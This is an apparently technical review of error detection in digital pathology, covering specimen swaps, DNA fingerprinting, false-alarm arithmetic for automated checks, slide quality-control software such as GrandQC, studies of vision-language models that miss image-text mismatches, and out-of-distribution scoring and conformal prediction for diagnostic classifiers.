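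These figures come from slides of the same tumour, which the laboratory probably prepared on the same day. Some of the meningioma patients had a second operation, on average almost four years after the first. When the researchers trained the networks on slides from the first operation and tested them on slides from later ones, the networks identified the right patient for only 10% to 14% of slides, compared with 61% to 65% in the earlier test. Ganz and colleagues conclude that their method is more likely to identify tumours than patients. The slides contained mostly tumour, so the study provides little evidence about healthy tissue.

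In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features of two foundation models reveal which patient and institution a slide came from, using 6,756 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. A simple classifier on these features identified the correct patient for 14% of slides with one model and 20% with the other, 45 and 65 times the rate expected by chance. It also identified the source institution with AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.980.

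With the model TITAN, slides from different patients at the same institution were 0.506 more similar than slides from different institutions, and slides from the same patient were 0.669 more similar. So about three quarters of the added similarity between a patient's own slides was also present between slides from different patients at the same institution. Part of this shared similarity is probably due to disease, since the archive's source codes are also tied to cancer type.

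This is a serious problem for detecting swaps, because swapped specimens usually pass through the same laboratory on the same day, often with the same suspected disease. The features that make matching look accurate in these studies would therefore be the same for both patients. A useful test would have to tell patients apart within a single day's batch of prostate biopsies, which neither study attempted.

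Matching could still help if one block out of a dozen is in the wrong case, because its tumour may look different from the tumour in the other 11. If the whole case is swapped, all 12 blocks will match each other, and only an earlier specimen from the same man could reveal the mistake.

### DNA comparison

DNA testing compares people's DNA, so it works whatever the tissue looks like. *Usage of DNA Fingerprinting Technology to Check Sample Error and Contamination* (Qin, Forster and colleagues, 2022) describes its use as a quality check in a cancer centre's molecular laboratory in Tampa, Florida. The test reads 16 short tandem repeat markers. A person inherits one copy of each marker from each parent, so a pure sample shows one or two peaks per marker. Three or more peaks at several markers indicate DNA from a second person. When the laboratory mixed two people's DNA, it could detect the smaller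 share at 5%, though this limit is less certain if the DNA is in poor condition.

Staff can run this check after a genetic test without new tissue, because enough DNA survives in the leftover fluid. But they compare that DNA with the original sample, so the check would not detect a mix-up that happened before the sample reached the laboratory.

Commercial surveys of prostate biopsies found complete swaps in roughly one patient in 400 to 600, so a laboratory that DNA-tested every biopsy would run hundreds of tests for each swap it found. Most laboratories therefore use DNA testing to resolve suspected swaps rather than to screen for them.

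### Why most alarms are false

Laboratories can easily run automated checks on every slide, but swaps are so rare that even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms. At the rate of 1.1 per 1,000 that American laboratories recorded, 110 of 100,000 slides would be mislabelled. If we assume that the tissue in 28 of these, about a quarter, comes from a different organ from the one in the record, an organ check with 90% sensitivity would find 25 of the 28. With 95% specificity, it would also raise about 5,000 false alarms on the other 99,972 slides, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

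The odds form of this calculation shows what it takes to do better. Before the check, the odds that a slide has tissue from the wrong organ are 28 to 99,972, or about 1 to 3,570. An alarm multiplies the odds by

sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18,

which gives 1 to 198. To make half of the alarms real, the multiplier would have to be about 3,570. With a sensitivity of 90%, that means a false-alarm rate of 1 in 4,000.

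A laboratory can raise the program's confidence threshold for alarms, or it can run a second check on the slides the program flags. The figures below for both designs are illustrative.

| Design | Wrong-organ slides found, of 28 | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 25 | 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Stricter threshold, 60% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 17 | 100 | 1 in 7 |
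| Second check of equal accuracy, with independent errors | 23 | 250 | 1 in 12 |
| Second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 23 | 2,500 | 1 in 110 |

The last row is the likely result if both checks use the same thumbnail, because a pale or scanty piece of tissue would cause errors in both. A better second check uses different evidence, such as the block photograph or inspection by a person. If someone needs 30 seconds to look at each flagged slide, reviewing 5,000 alarms takes about 42 hours, or an hour and 40 minutes for each real error.

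Existing organ classifiers fall far short of 95% specificity. With a balanced accuracy of 62%, raising an alarm at every disagreement would flag roughly 38,000 slides in 100,000, depending on the mix of organs. When Aswolinskiy and colleagues kept only the confident predictions, which covered 53% of the slides, balanced accuracy rose to 74%. That would still mean around 14,000 alarms, and any misfiled slide among the other 47% would go unchecked. A much stricter threshold might work, but these two figures aren't enough to tell.

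The calculation is probably too favourable in two other ways. The rate of 110 in 100,000 counts errors that staff noticed, mostly within a step or two, so many would be corrected before the slide reached a scanner. A pathologist who sees colon in a prostate case will also notice the error without help. People mainly miss swaps within one organ, which the check cannot detect. An organ check is therefore most useful where no pathologist looks at the slide first, such as when software reads slides unattended or a researcher assembles thousands of archived slides for training.

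### When the request contradicts the image

Unlike ordinary classifiers, vision-language models receive the request form as text along with the image, so a model told that a specimen is prostate could reply that the image shows colon. Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that models rarely point out such mismatches, but the tests used radiology images and clinical photographs, and most of the models have since been replaced.

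Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, came closest to imitating a mislabelled specimen. They replaced the images in 203 orthopaedic cases with ones of another body part, so that, for example, the history of a knee injury came with a shoulder scan. They asked the models for a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, with no hint of a problem. A model passed only if it pointed out the contradiction.

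| Model | Mismatches noticed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 1.0% |

A typical failure was to diagnose a torn knee ligament from a picture of a shoulder.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, used newer models and subtler contradictions. They gave the models 1,000 chest radiographs with text from the patients' records and asked whether each was normal or abnormal. Then they replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis.

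| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Image only | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Image from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The last figure is what a model that ignored the image would score. If the text alone leads to the right answer 83% of the time, text with the opposite meaning should lead to the wrong answer 83% of the time, leaving an accuracy of 17%. The row above that figure corresponds to a swap, in which a patient's history arrives with someone else's radiograph. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models kept giving the diagnosis that fitted the history. That diagnosis may happen to be right for the patient, but the swap goes unnoticed and the image adds nothing to the report.

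The test made models choose between two answers, so they had no obvious way to flag the pairing as wrong. The result therefore shows which source they followed, not whether they could have detected the conflict. Irrelevant text had little effect on the same models. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 with up to five unrelated reports added, such as one on a knee radiograph.

*Trick-or-Treat* (November 2026) paired 40 real chest radiographs with 80 computer-generated clinical photographs. Some pairs pointed to a single disease, such as chickenpox pneumonia, and others did not. Three leading models misread photographs, especially when the wrong reading fitted the rest of the case. Newer models seem to have the same weakness, though the benchmark is small and its photographs are synthetic.

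Researchers do not appear to have tested diagnostic systems on pathology slides paired with a request that names the wrong organ. Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to this. In *DALPHIN* (2026), which compares AI assistants with pathologists, most prompts state the tissue type, such as lung. This information is always correct, so a model is not penalized for relying on it. Changing the organ named in the prompt would turn the same slides into a test of swapped specimens.

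Training data may also make models less likely to flag mismatches between a slide and its accompanying text. *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025) describes ANTONI-α, an open model trained on slides and questions derived from pathology reports. A report often covers several slides and stains, but the model received only one slide, so some of its training answers described tissue that was not in the image. This training rewards a model for matching text that the image does not support. ANTONI-α also does not receive the patient's age, history or bench description, so it cannot compare them with the slide.

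A safer design would initially withhold the request from the model. The model would identify the tissue from the image alone, and ordinary software would compare the result with the record. Like other organ checks, this would raise false alarms and miss swaps between specimens from the same organ, but the request could not influence the model's reading of the image.

### Resolving a suspected swap

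Staff usually first suspect a swapped or mislabelled specimen because a result does not fit the patient. The laboratory holds the report and works backwards, comparing the slide with its block, the block with the bench description, and the description with the container and request form. Tracking records help because they show which specimens staff handled just before and after the suspect one. *Digital transformation of pathology*, an expert opinion paper from the European Society of Pathology, recommends that every sample be traceable and audited from accessioning until the report is released.

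A swap affects two patients, so staff also look for a second patient whose result does not fit. If they cannot resolve the question from the records or the remaining tissue, they order a DNA test. For a suspected wrong block, the College of American Pathologists describes taking thin shavings from that block and from another block known to belong to the patient. The second block needs to have been handled separately from the first. If both came from the same container, they may have been part of the same swap, and blood or a cheek swab is a better reference.

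Testing the other patient's block as well makes the result easier to interpret. If the suspect block does not match the patient and the other block does, the two were exchanged. If neither matches, a third person's tissue is involved or the reference is wrong. If the suspect block matches, there was no swap. Raina and colleagues found this last pattern in New Delhi, where the label was right but laboratory staff had sampled the wrong part of the breast.

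Qin and colleagues describe a suspected swap with an even simpler explanation. In one batch of genetic tests, a patient with polycythaemia vera, a disease in which the bone marrow makes too many red blood cells, tested negative for the JAK2 V617F mutation, which nearly all patients with the disease have. Another patient in the batch, whose diagnosis was recorded as "MF", tested positive. Staff read "MF" as mycosis fungoides, a skin lymphoma that usually lacks the mutation. Each result would have suited the other patient, as would be expected if the samples had been swapped.

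The laboratory compared the DNA fingerprints of both test preparations with those of the original samples, and both matched. Staff then rechecked the diagnosis and found that "MF" stood for myelofibrosis, a bone marrow disease in which the mutation is common. The positive result and the sample's label were both correct. Someone had misread the abbreviation in the record, so a program comparing the test result with the recorded diagnosis would have raised the same false alarm.

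## Software that checks slide quality first

Quality control (QC) software checks a scan for folds, blur, bubbles and faded stains before a pathologist or a diagnostic program reads it. These checks don't catch swapped specimens, because a swap isn't visible in the image.

Checking every scan by eye takes more staff than many laboratories have. Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026), in *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, cite an estimate of one full-time employee for every three or four busy scanners. Their laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal, makes more than 1,000 scans a day and relies on pathologists to ask for a new scan when an image is poor. The researchers ran GrandQC, a free quality-control program, on all 544 biopsy slides from one day in 2025. It took a median of 24 seconds per slide, so a laptop could finish the day's biopsies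 overnight. It marked a median of 1.46% of the tissue area as damaged, mostly by dark spots and blur. The study tested whether the program could handle the workload but did not check the accuracy of its marks.

### From a scan to a decision

A QC program first separates tissue from bare glass, then labels each region of tissue as clean or as a type of artefact. Finally, a rule determines from the labels whether to keep the region, drop it, rescan the slide, cut a new section or refer the case to a person.

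Scotto, Patti and colleagues (2026), in *SlideInspect*, describe a program that covers all of these steps. It sorts artefacts by the repair they need.

| Finding | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Few or no artefacts on the tissue | None |
| Tissue out of focus | Scan the slide again |
| Bubbles, dust, pen marks or a bad coverslip over the tissue | Replace the coverslip |
| Severe damage, mainly large folds | Cut a new section |

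Position matters as well as size. One slide had many bubbles, but none lay over the tissue, and SlideInspect recommended no action.

To derive the rule, the developers measured the area of each type of artefact, its overlap with the tissue and the quality of the stain on 410 slides, then trained a classifier to reproduce the action that a pathologist had chosen for each slide. On 97 other slides, the classifier agreed with the pathologist on 90 (93%). That figure measures agreement with only one pathologist, and another might tolerate more damage. The list of actions also has none for tissue already damaged in the block.

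### Programs that learn artefacts from examples

In supervised segmentation, people outline artefacts by hand and a network learns from the outlines to classify every pixel. GrandQC, the best-known example, comes from the group that ran the 2021 stress test of a prostate cancer detector. One network, trained on 208 slides, finds the tissue. A second, trained on 420, sorts that tissue into clean tissue, folds, blur, pen marks, air bubbles or slide edges, and dark spots or foreign objects.

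Developers usually score such programs with the Dice coefficient, which is F1 calculated over pixels. If A is the set of pixels that an annotator marked and B is the set that the program marked,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of pixels in A and A ∩ B contains the pixels in both sets. If the annotator marks 100 pixels, the program marks 120, and 80 are in both sets, Dice is 160/220, or 0.73.

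*GrandQC* reports a Dice score of 0.957 for separating tissue from glass on 100 slides, and 0.919 to 0.938 for recognizing clean tissue on 318 deliberately damaged slides. The score for clean tissue can be high even if a program misses small artefacts. On a slide where artefacts cover 2% of the tissue, a program that called everything clean would score 2 × 98 / (98 + 100), or 0.99. Scores for single types of artefact were lower, down to 0.325 for dark spots and foreign objects in the version the developers recommend for routine use. GrandQC often mistook the threads in the test slides for the edges of air bubbles, which matters little if both defects lead to the same repair.

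GrandQC also makes more serious errors. It can mistake the pigment in heavily pigmented melanomas of the eye for air bubbles, and it marked too many dark spots on fatty tissue in slides from one department. Users can switch off a category that causes trouble, but they have to notice the problem first.

HistoART's developers retrained an existing foundation model, UNI, instead of training a network from scratch. HistoART classifies whole patches as clean or damaged, so it cannot trace the exact outline of a fold. Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026), in *The APL Doesn't Fall Far from the Tree*, compared HistoART with GrandQC on 15 ovarian cancer slides from Edinburgh. HistoART detected damaged patches with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.66 or 0.67 for GrandQC, depending on the patch size. GrandQC often marked too large an area as out of focus, and HistoART marked normal fat as an artefact.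 Neither was good at finding folds.

### Programs that learn clean tissue

Supervised programs can recognize only the kinds of artefact that someone has annotated. The alternative is to train a generative model on clean tissue alone and flag whatever it reconstructs badly, which could in principle reveal defects that no annotator thought of. DiffusionQC works this way, as does the detector that Moutselos and Maglogiannis rebuilt for their study of small test sets.

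A diffusion detector adds random noise ε to a compressed version of the patch, and the model estimates the noise as ε̂. For each small area of the patch, the software calculates the error

e = (ε̂ − ε)².

The software smooths the errors into a map and marks the areas above a threshold.

A high error only means that the training patches contained little like this area, which may also be true of healthy tissue or a rare disease. An artefact detector of this kind therefore cannot tell unfamiliar disease from damage.

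On the AIRAQC slides, GrandQC found more of every type of artefact than the rebuilt diffusion detector did. The figures below are the shares of annotated pixels that each program found, counting only the area that the software treated as tissue.

| Artefact | GrandQC | Rebuilt diffusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.963 | 0.892 |
| Pen marks | 0.980 | 0.526 |
| Folds | 0.819 | 0.455 |
| Air bubbles | 0.967 | 0.577 |

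The figures for air bubbles and folds are very uncertain. The diffusion detector was slightly more precise, as 66% of the pixels it marked were artefacts according to the annotators, compared with 62% for GrandQC. Part of such differences is chance, because the same diffusion detector, trained twice, wrongly marked 4.2% of the tissue on clean slides the first time and 2.8% the second.

GrandQC therefore looks excellent on AIRAQC and poor on the Edinburgh slides. Annotation rules may explain some of the gap, because Agasi and colleagues counted patches of blood and of mostly bare glass as artefacts, and GrandQC has no category for blood. But GrandQC also did badly on blur, the most common artefact in the Edinburgh slides, so the rules probably don't explain all of it. Parreño Centeno and colleagues found that their own program's Dice score for artefacts was 0.24 to 0.29 higher than GrandQC's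 on regions their team had annotated, but it was still only 0.41 to 0.46. Their annotations count floaters as artefacts but put them in one class with all other defects, so the scores do not show how many floaters the program finds.

Agasi and colleagues also tried to avoid annotation, by grouping unusual patches according to UNI's feature vectors. Their method matched HistoART on the Edinburgh slides, with an AUROC of 0.90. Without refitting, its AUROC fell to 0.75 on slides from several American hospitals, while HistoART scored 0.92. Their method also marked necrosis (dead tissue, common in tumours) as an artefact. A laboratory choosing a QC program would do better to test it on its own slides than to rely on published rankings.

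### Tissue that the first step misses

Every later step depends on finding the tissue, and many pipelines find it by colour. Stained tissue is colourful and glass is nearly white, so the software measures each pixel's saturation, or vividness. Otsu's method, a standard calculation, then picks the cut-off that best divides the pixels into two groups.

The colour method fails on tissue that is mostly empty space. Lung is full of air, and laboratory solvents dissolve the fat out of fatty tissue and leave holes. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) compared the colour method on 16 slides with an entropy method, which measures how much the texture varies from place to place. On one lung slide, the colour method missed 52% of the tissue that the entropy method found. On slides with thick marker ink, it kept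 the ink and discarded tissue, including some dense cancer. CLAM's default tissue detection is similar to the colour method.

The omissions also harm detectors that learn clean tissue, because any tissue missing from the training patches later looks abnormal. On slides without artefacts, the researchers' diffusion detector wrongly marked 10.2% of the tissue when they chose the training patches by colour, 1.6% when they used the entropy method, and 0.9% when they used GrandQC's tissue outlines. On a breast slide rich in fat, switching from colour to entropy reduced the wrongly marked share from 47% to 7%. The improvement remained when the researchers cut the larger set of patches down to the size of the smaller one, so it did not come from having more patches.

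These results come from only four clean slides. On 55 clean images from SlideInspect's public test set, the better training patches lowered the false marks from 22.6% to 17.7%. This drop did not meet the standard the researchers had set for confirming the effect.

Colour methods also discard blurred tissue because it is paler. The tissue step in the study of small test sets lost 41% of the annotated blur this way. On one slide, with the same stain, scanner and cut-offs throughout, that step kept 49% of the blurred area but 88.5% of the folds. Moutselos and Maglogiannis advise developers to ask in advance which image property the tissue step relies on and whether the artefact changes it.

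Settings chosen for one collection may also fail on another. Schaumberg, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *iQC*, ran HistoQC, an older program based on simple pixel measurements, on 3,736 slides from five medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. With its default settings, HistoQC found no tissue on 89.9% of the slides and excluded them. After the researchers adjusted the settings, it excluded 16.7%. The same defaults had accepted 94% of prostate slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

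Trained tissue-detection models seem more dependable. Two analysts checked GrandQC's tissue outlines on 600 routine slides from five departments and found no important tissue missing, although they judged this by eye.

Checking slide quality first may affect individual diagnoses without changing average accuracy. Moutselos and Maglogiannis cite a study of prostate cancer grading in which a trained tissue detector replaced a threshold method. Overall grading accuracy did not change significantly, but tissue detection failed completely on fewer slides. A few such failures have little effect on an average over many slides, yet each one could leave a patient's biopsy unread.

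### Whether to exclude damaged regions

Once a program has marked a damaged region, the simplest rule is to hide that region from the diagnostic program. *GrandQC* provides good evidence for doing so. Two programs that outline cancer wrongly reported tumour in 7 of 33 benign regions of bowel and 18 of 105 benign regions of lung because of artefacts. After GrandQC masked the artefacts, the same programs reported no tumour in any of these regions. Borrecho and colleagues cite work in which removing damaged patches raised the AUROC for detecting metastases and classifying lung cancer from 0.88 to between 0.92 and 0.93.

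Masking cannot restore the tissue underneath. If a masked fold covers a small tumour, the diagnostic program reads only the rest of the slide and reports the slide as benign. If a tumour fills a single patch and artefacts fall at random, masking 1.46% of the tissue, the median in Coimbra, would hide about one such tumour in 70. The program might have misread the damaged tumour anyway, and the mask at least records which part it did not read. But that record helps the patient only if a pathologist sees it, and *GrandQC* suggests human review when the masked area is large.

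In November 2026 Parreño Centeno and colleagues tested several exclusion rules with TileNet, a program that estimates how much of each patch is tissue, background or artefact and lets the user set the limits. They trained CLAM models to find metastases on 244 lymph node slides from Camelyon16, using 4,000 patches from each slide. The AUROC was 0.758 when patches were drawn at random from the whole scan, including bare glass. Excluding patches that were more than half background raised it to 0.839.

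This gain comes mostly from excluding empty glass. Rules that excluded only patches with artefacts brought no clear improvement, and the strictest lowered the AUROC by 0.047. A rule that limited both background and artefacts raised the share of patches showing tumour from 1.1% to 5.6%, or from about 45 to 220 patches per slide, which gave the models far more tumour to learn from.

Ordinary pipelines already skip most bare glass. With CLAM's tissue detection, the average AUROC on the same slides was 0.886, higher than with any TileNet rule. CLAM's selection and the rule that limited both background and artefacts disagreed on 17 slides in all three training runs. CLAM's selection was right every time on 14 of them, and TileNet's on two. The comparison is not exact, because the two methods draw on different sets of patches, but it gives no reason to replace CLAM's selection with TileNet's. The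 experiment does not prove that artefacts are harmless, because TileNet classed 21 of 36 scanner marks mainly as background, and a rule aimed only at artefacts could let them through.

A second experiment tested the removal of artefacts more directly, using models trained to separate squamous cell carcinoma from normal lung on frozen sections. Excluding every patch with any sign of an artefact cut the pool by 43%, from 45,211 patches to 25,748. The researchers then trained each model on 18,183 patches from the same patients, so that only the tolerance for artefacts differed.

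| Artefact allowed in a training patch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| Up to 1% of the area | 89.2% |
| Up to 5% of the area | 89.2% |
| Any amount | 88.0% |

These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the test slides came from only ten patients. The design also favours strict rules, because the training sets were the same size, which removes a lenient rule's main advantage of more data, and because all the test patches were free of visible artefacts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether training on damaged patches helps a model read damaged slides, though the same group's PathQCAug results suggest that it does.

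Deciding how much damage makes a patch unusable also takes judgement. A pathologist from another institution reviewed 100 small image patches, most of them with artefacts, and called 43 usable, 45 unusable and 12 uncertain. The researchers compared these ratings with a rule that accepted patches with at most 1% artefact and at least half tissue. When the rule used hand-drawn outlines, it rejected 22 of the 43 usable patches and kept only one of the unusable ones. With TileNet's estimates, it rejected 18 usable patches and kept five unusable ones.

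Such a strict rule may be acceptable when developers assemble training data, because other slides can replace the lost patches. But it could discard readable tumour from a patient's only biopsy. A safer design would keep lightly damaged tissue and respond to heavy damage with a new scan, a new section or a referral to a pathologist.

### Slides that are poor throughout

QC software can also reveal problems that affect a whole laboratory. *GrandQC* compares slides from 19 departments by the average share of tissue with artefacts. Folds suggest a fault in cutting, and bubbles suggest one in mounting the coverslip. When one department scanned the same slides on two scanners, one machine produced many more blurred areas. The ranking of departments also reflects the program's mistakes, such as the dark spots it wrongly marked on one department's fatty tissue. The best-scoring department had supplied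 a research collection prepared with unusual care.

Schaumberg and colleagues' iQC checks slide quality by testing whether software can identify the type of specimen on a slide, which the hospital already knows. Prostate needle biopsies look like thin strands, while tissue from surgery forms larger blocks. If the stain is good and the software can find the tissue, simple statistics about its shape should be enough to distinguish the two. The AUROC for this task was at least 0.9966 at the Veterans Affairs centres with good slides and 0.7115 at one centre with consistently poor slides.

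A pathologist thought faded stains and differences in laboratory methods were the likely causes. According to Schaumberg and colleagues, slides with such failures may be unfit for diagnosis on glass as well as on screen, so rescanning would not help. The method needs no annotation, but it assesses the quality of a collection rather than of a single slide. iQC's separate check of individual slides flagged only 2 of 3,736 for too little tissue, although one of the five centres had poor slides throughout. Errors in the hospital's record of the operation could also lower the AUROC, even if the slides were perfect.

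Tissue can also decay before it reaches formalin, and a program that looks for folds and blur will not measure this. *PathQC* (2025), which is unrelated to PathQCAug, describes a program that predicts two signs of decay from ordinary slides: the RNA integrity number, a laboratory measure of how far the tissue's RNA has broken down, and a pathologist's score for autolysis, the digestion of cells by their own enzymes. The developers used 25,306 samples of normal tissue from 970 people who had died.

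The average correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.47 for RNA and 0.45 for autolysis, so the predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Results differed greatly between organs: the correlation for RNA was 0.81 in the adrenal gland and 0.17 in nerve, and for autolysis it was 0.83 in the colon and 0.13 in nerve. All the samples came from dead bodies, and none contained tumours. Researchers would need to test the program separately on surgical specimens that went into formalin too late, and on tumours, where necrosis might look like decay.

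## Detecting inputs a model should not judge

Quality-control software is designed to detect the kinds of damage its developers expected. An undamaged slide can still show something outside a diagnostic program's list of answers, such as a rare tumour, and most classifiers will choose an answer from the list anyway. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) cite a program for distinguishing two types of lung cancer that confidently assigned one of them to 21.5% of slides showing other cancers from other organs.

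Researchers call inputs that are unlike a model's training data out-of-distribution (OOD). To detect them, a program calculates a score s(x) for each slide x, which is low for unfamiliar slides. If s(x) is below a threshold τ, the program abstains and refers the slide to a person. Otherwise it reports its diagnosis.

Developers usually set τ from familiar slides alone, because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar slide. A common rule is to keep 95% of familiar slides, so for 1,000 of them, τ lies just above the 50th lowest score. The program then refers 50 of every 1,000 familiar slides needlessly, even in a laboratory that never receives an unfamiliar one.

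### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The last layer of a classifier gives each diagnosis k a raw number zₖ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits of a model with three answers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Three common scores need only these numbers:

- maximum softmax probability = the largest pₖ
- maximum logit = the largest zₖ
- energy score = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

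Many papers define energy as the negative of the last quantity, so that familiar images have low energy. Suppose a prostate program chooses between benign tissue, low-grade cancer and high-grade cancer, and produces these logits, in that order, for three slides:

| Slide | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical high-grade cancer | 0, 1, 5 | 0.98 | 5 | 5.02 |
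| Cancer between low and high grade | 0, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 5.70 |
| Stomach lining | −3, −2, 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 2.02 |

Each logit for the stomach slide is 3 lower than the matching one for the typical cancer. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax score cannot separate the two slides, although the other two scores can. The softmax score instead flags the borderline cancer, which is a difficult case but a familiar kind of tissue.

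Maximum logit and energy scores work only if unfamiliar tissue produces low logits. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because it rewards correct probabilities, which do not change when every logit shifts by the same amount.

### Ensembles, distances and reconstruction

Developers can train several networks from different random starting points and use disagreement between them to detect unfamiliar tissue. Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, found that this often worked less well than using the uncertainty of the average output, although disagreement should in theory be the better sign. If four networks give a slide cancer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, the average is 0.5, the same as if all four had given 0.5. But the conflicting outputs probably mean that the networks learned nothing definite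 about this tissue, while four outputs of 0.5 indicate a borderline case. Networks can also agree on images far from anything in their training data, and running several of them multiplies the computation required.

Distance methods compare a slide's feature vector h with the vectors of the training slides. The Mahalanobis distance from the average vector μ of a diagnosis is given by

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

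where Σ records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. A gap of 2 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 counts as 4, while the same gap in a feature with a standard deviation of 2 counts as 1. The score is the negative of the distance to the nearest diagnosis. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, used this method to look for drug damage in mouse livers, with a separate threshold for each type of tissue because some types vary more than others. Their system called 0.16% of diseased tissue healthy and 0.35% of healthy tissue diseased. The healthy areas with the most unusual scores had little stored glycogen or lay at the squashed edge of the section, so a large distance is not by itself a sign of disease.

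Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild familiar images, then treat a large rebuilding error as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. The diffusion-based artefact detector that Moutselos and Maglogiannis rebuilt uses a related design. The amount of compression is hard to choose. According to *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, strong compression blurs normal tissue as well, while weak compression lets the network rebuild abnormal tissue accurately, which hides the abnormality. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* describes a slide-level model that includes such a network, so it can both classify a slide and score how unfamiliar it is.

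### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a list of plausible diagnoses, and the program abstains when the list has more than one entry. To get lists that contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, developers follow three steps:

1. For each patient in a calibration group with known diagnoses, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct diagnosis.
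2. Sort these values and choose a cut-off q near the 95% point. With 100 patients, q is the 96th smallest value, because 101 × 0.95 is 95.95.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. A patient with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one diagnosis, and a patient with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both, so the case goes to a pathologist. The 95% guarantee holds for new patients from the same population as the calibration group, whatever classifier produced the probabilities.

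Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible diagnoses, to biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested the method on several cancer classification tasks and found that the list contained the right diagnosis for 79.7% of the samples that the model had misclassified. This figure means little without the length of the lists, since a list of every diagnosis always contains the right one.

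Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, tested how a change in population affects TRUECAM, a system that separates the two main types of lung cancer and combines conformal prediction with an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. With familiar slides and a 95% target, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 of 89 patients and cut the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4.

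The researchers then added an equal number of slides of normal lung, for which neither of the two cancers on the lists could be the right answer. Without the OOD score, the lists contained the right answer only 47.7% of the time. This is about what we would expect, since a method that is right for 95% of the cancer slides and none of the normal ones would be right 47.5% of the time overall. Conformal prediction therefore cannot replace a check for unfamiliar slides.

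Adding the OOD score raised the figure to 93.1%, at a threshold that caught 98% of the normal slides but also rejected 13.1% of the familiar lung cancer slides. A further step in TRUECAM lengthens the lists as the expected share of undetected normal slides rises. This kept the figure close to 95%, but the system abstained more often.

The best score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs depended on the encoder. With an older network trained from scratch, a score based on probabilities had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.910 for a more elaborate uncertainty measure. With the foundation model CONCH, the uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 0.993 and the probability score 0.854.

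### Two benchmarks from 2024

Oh and colleagues compared nine single-network scores and two ensemble scores on patches. For one dataset, they trained classifiers on six of nine types of colorectal tissue and checked whether each score could detect the other three as new. For another, they held back two of eight types of breast tumour.

Oh and colleagues also damaged patches of familiar tissue, but here they wanted a detector to refer only the patches that the classifier got wrong, since a slightly blurred patch that is still classified correctly does not need referral. They criticize earlier studies for ignoring this difference. One study had rewarded detectors for rejecting prostate biopsies that contained colon tissue, although a strip of colon usually leaves the prostate diagnosis unchanged.

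No score was best at both recognizing new tissue and predicting errors on damaged patches, so a laboratory may need two. Scores based on feature vectors generally did best at recognizing new tissue. With one pretrained network, the distance to the nearest training patches had an AUROC of 0.92 on the colorectal data, compared with 0.82 for maximum softmax probability. For predicting errors on damaged patches, softmax probability and the ensemble's average uncertainty generally did better. Later work has not found a score that is always best. *StaDis*, which measures how stable a model's response is when the input changes slightly, ranked first in 23 of the 38 experiments its developers ran.

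Dippel and colleagues tested anomaly detection on whole slides of stomach and colon biopsies from routine work at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 other diseases made up the rest. Their best method, outlier exposure, trains a network to separate patches of common findings in one organ from patches of other organs, such as prostate, kidney and liver. The network is not trained on the rare diseases. A patch's anomaly score is the network's estimated probability that it belongs to the other-organ group, and a slide's score is the average of its highest-scoring 10% of patches.

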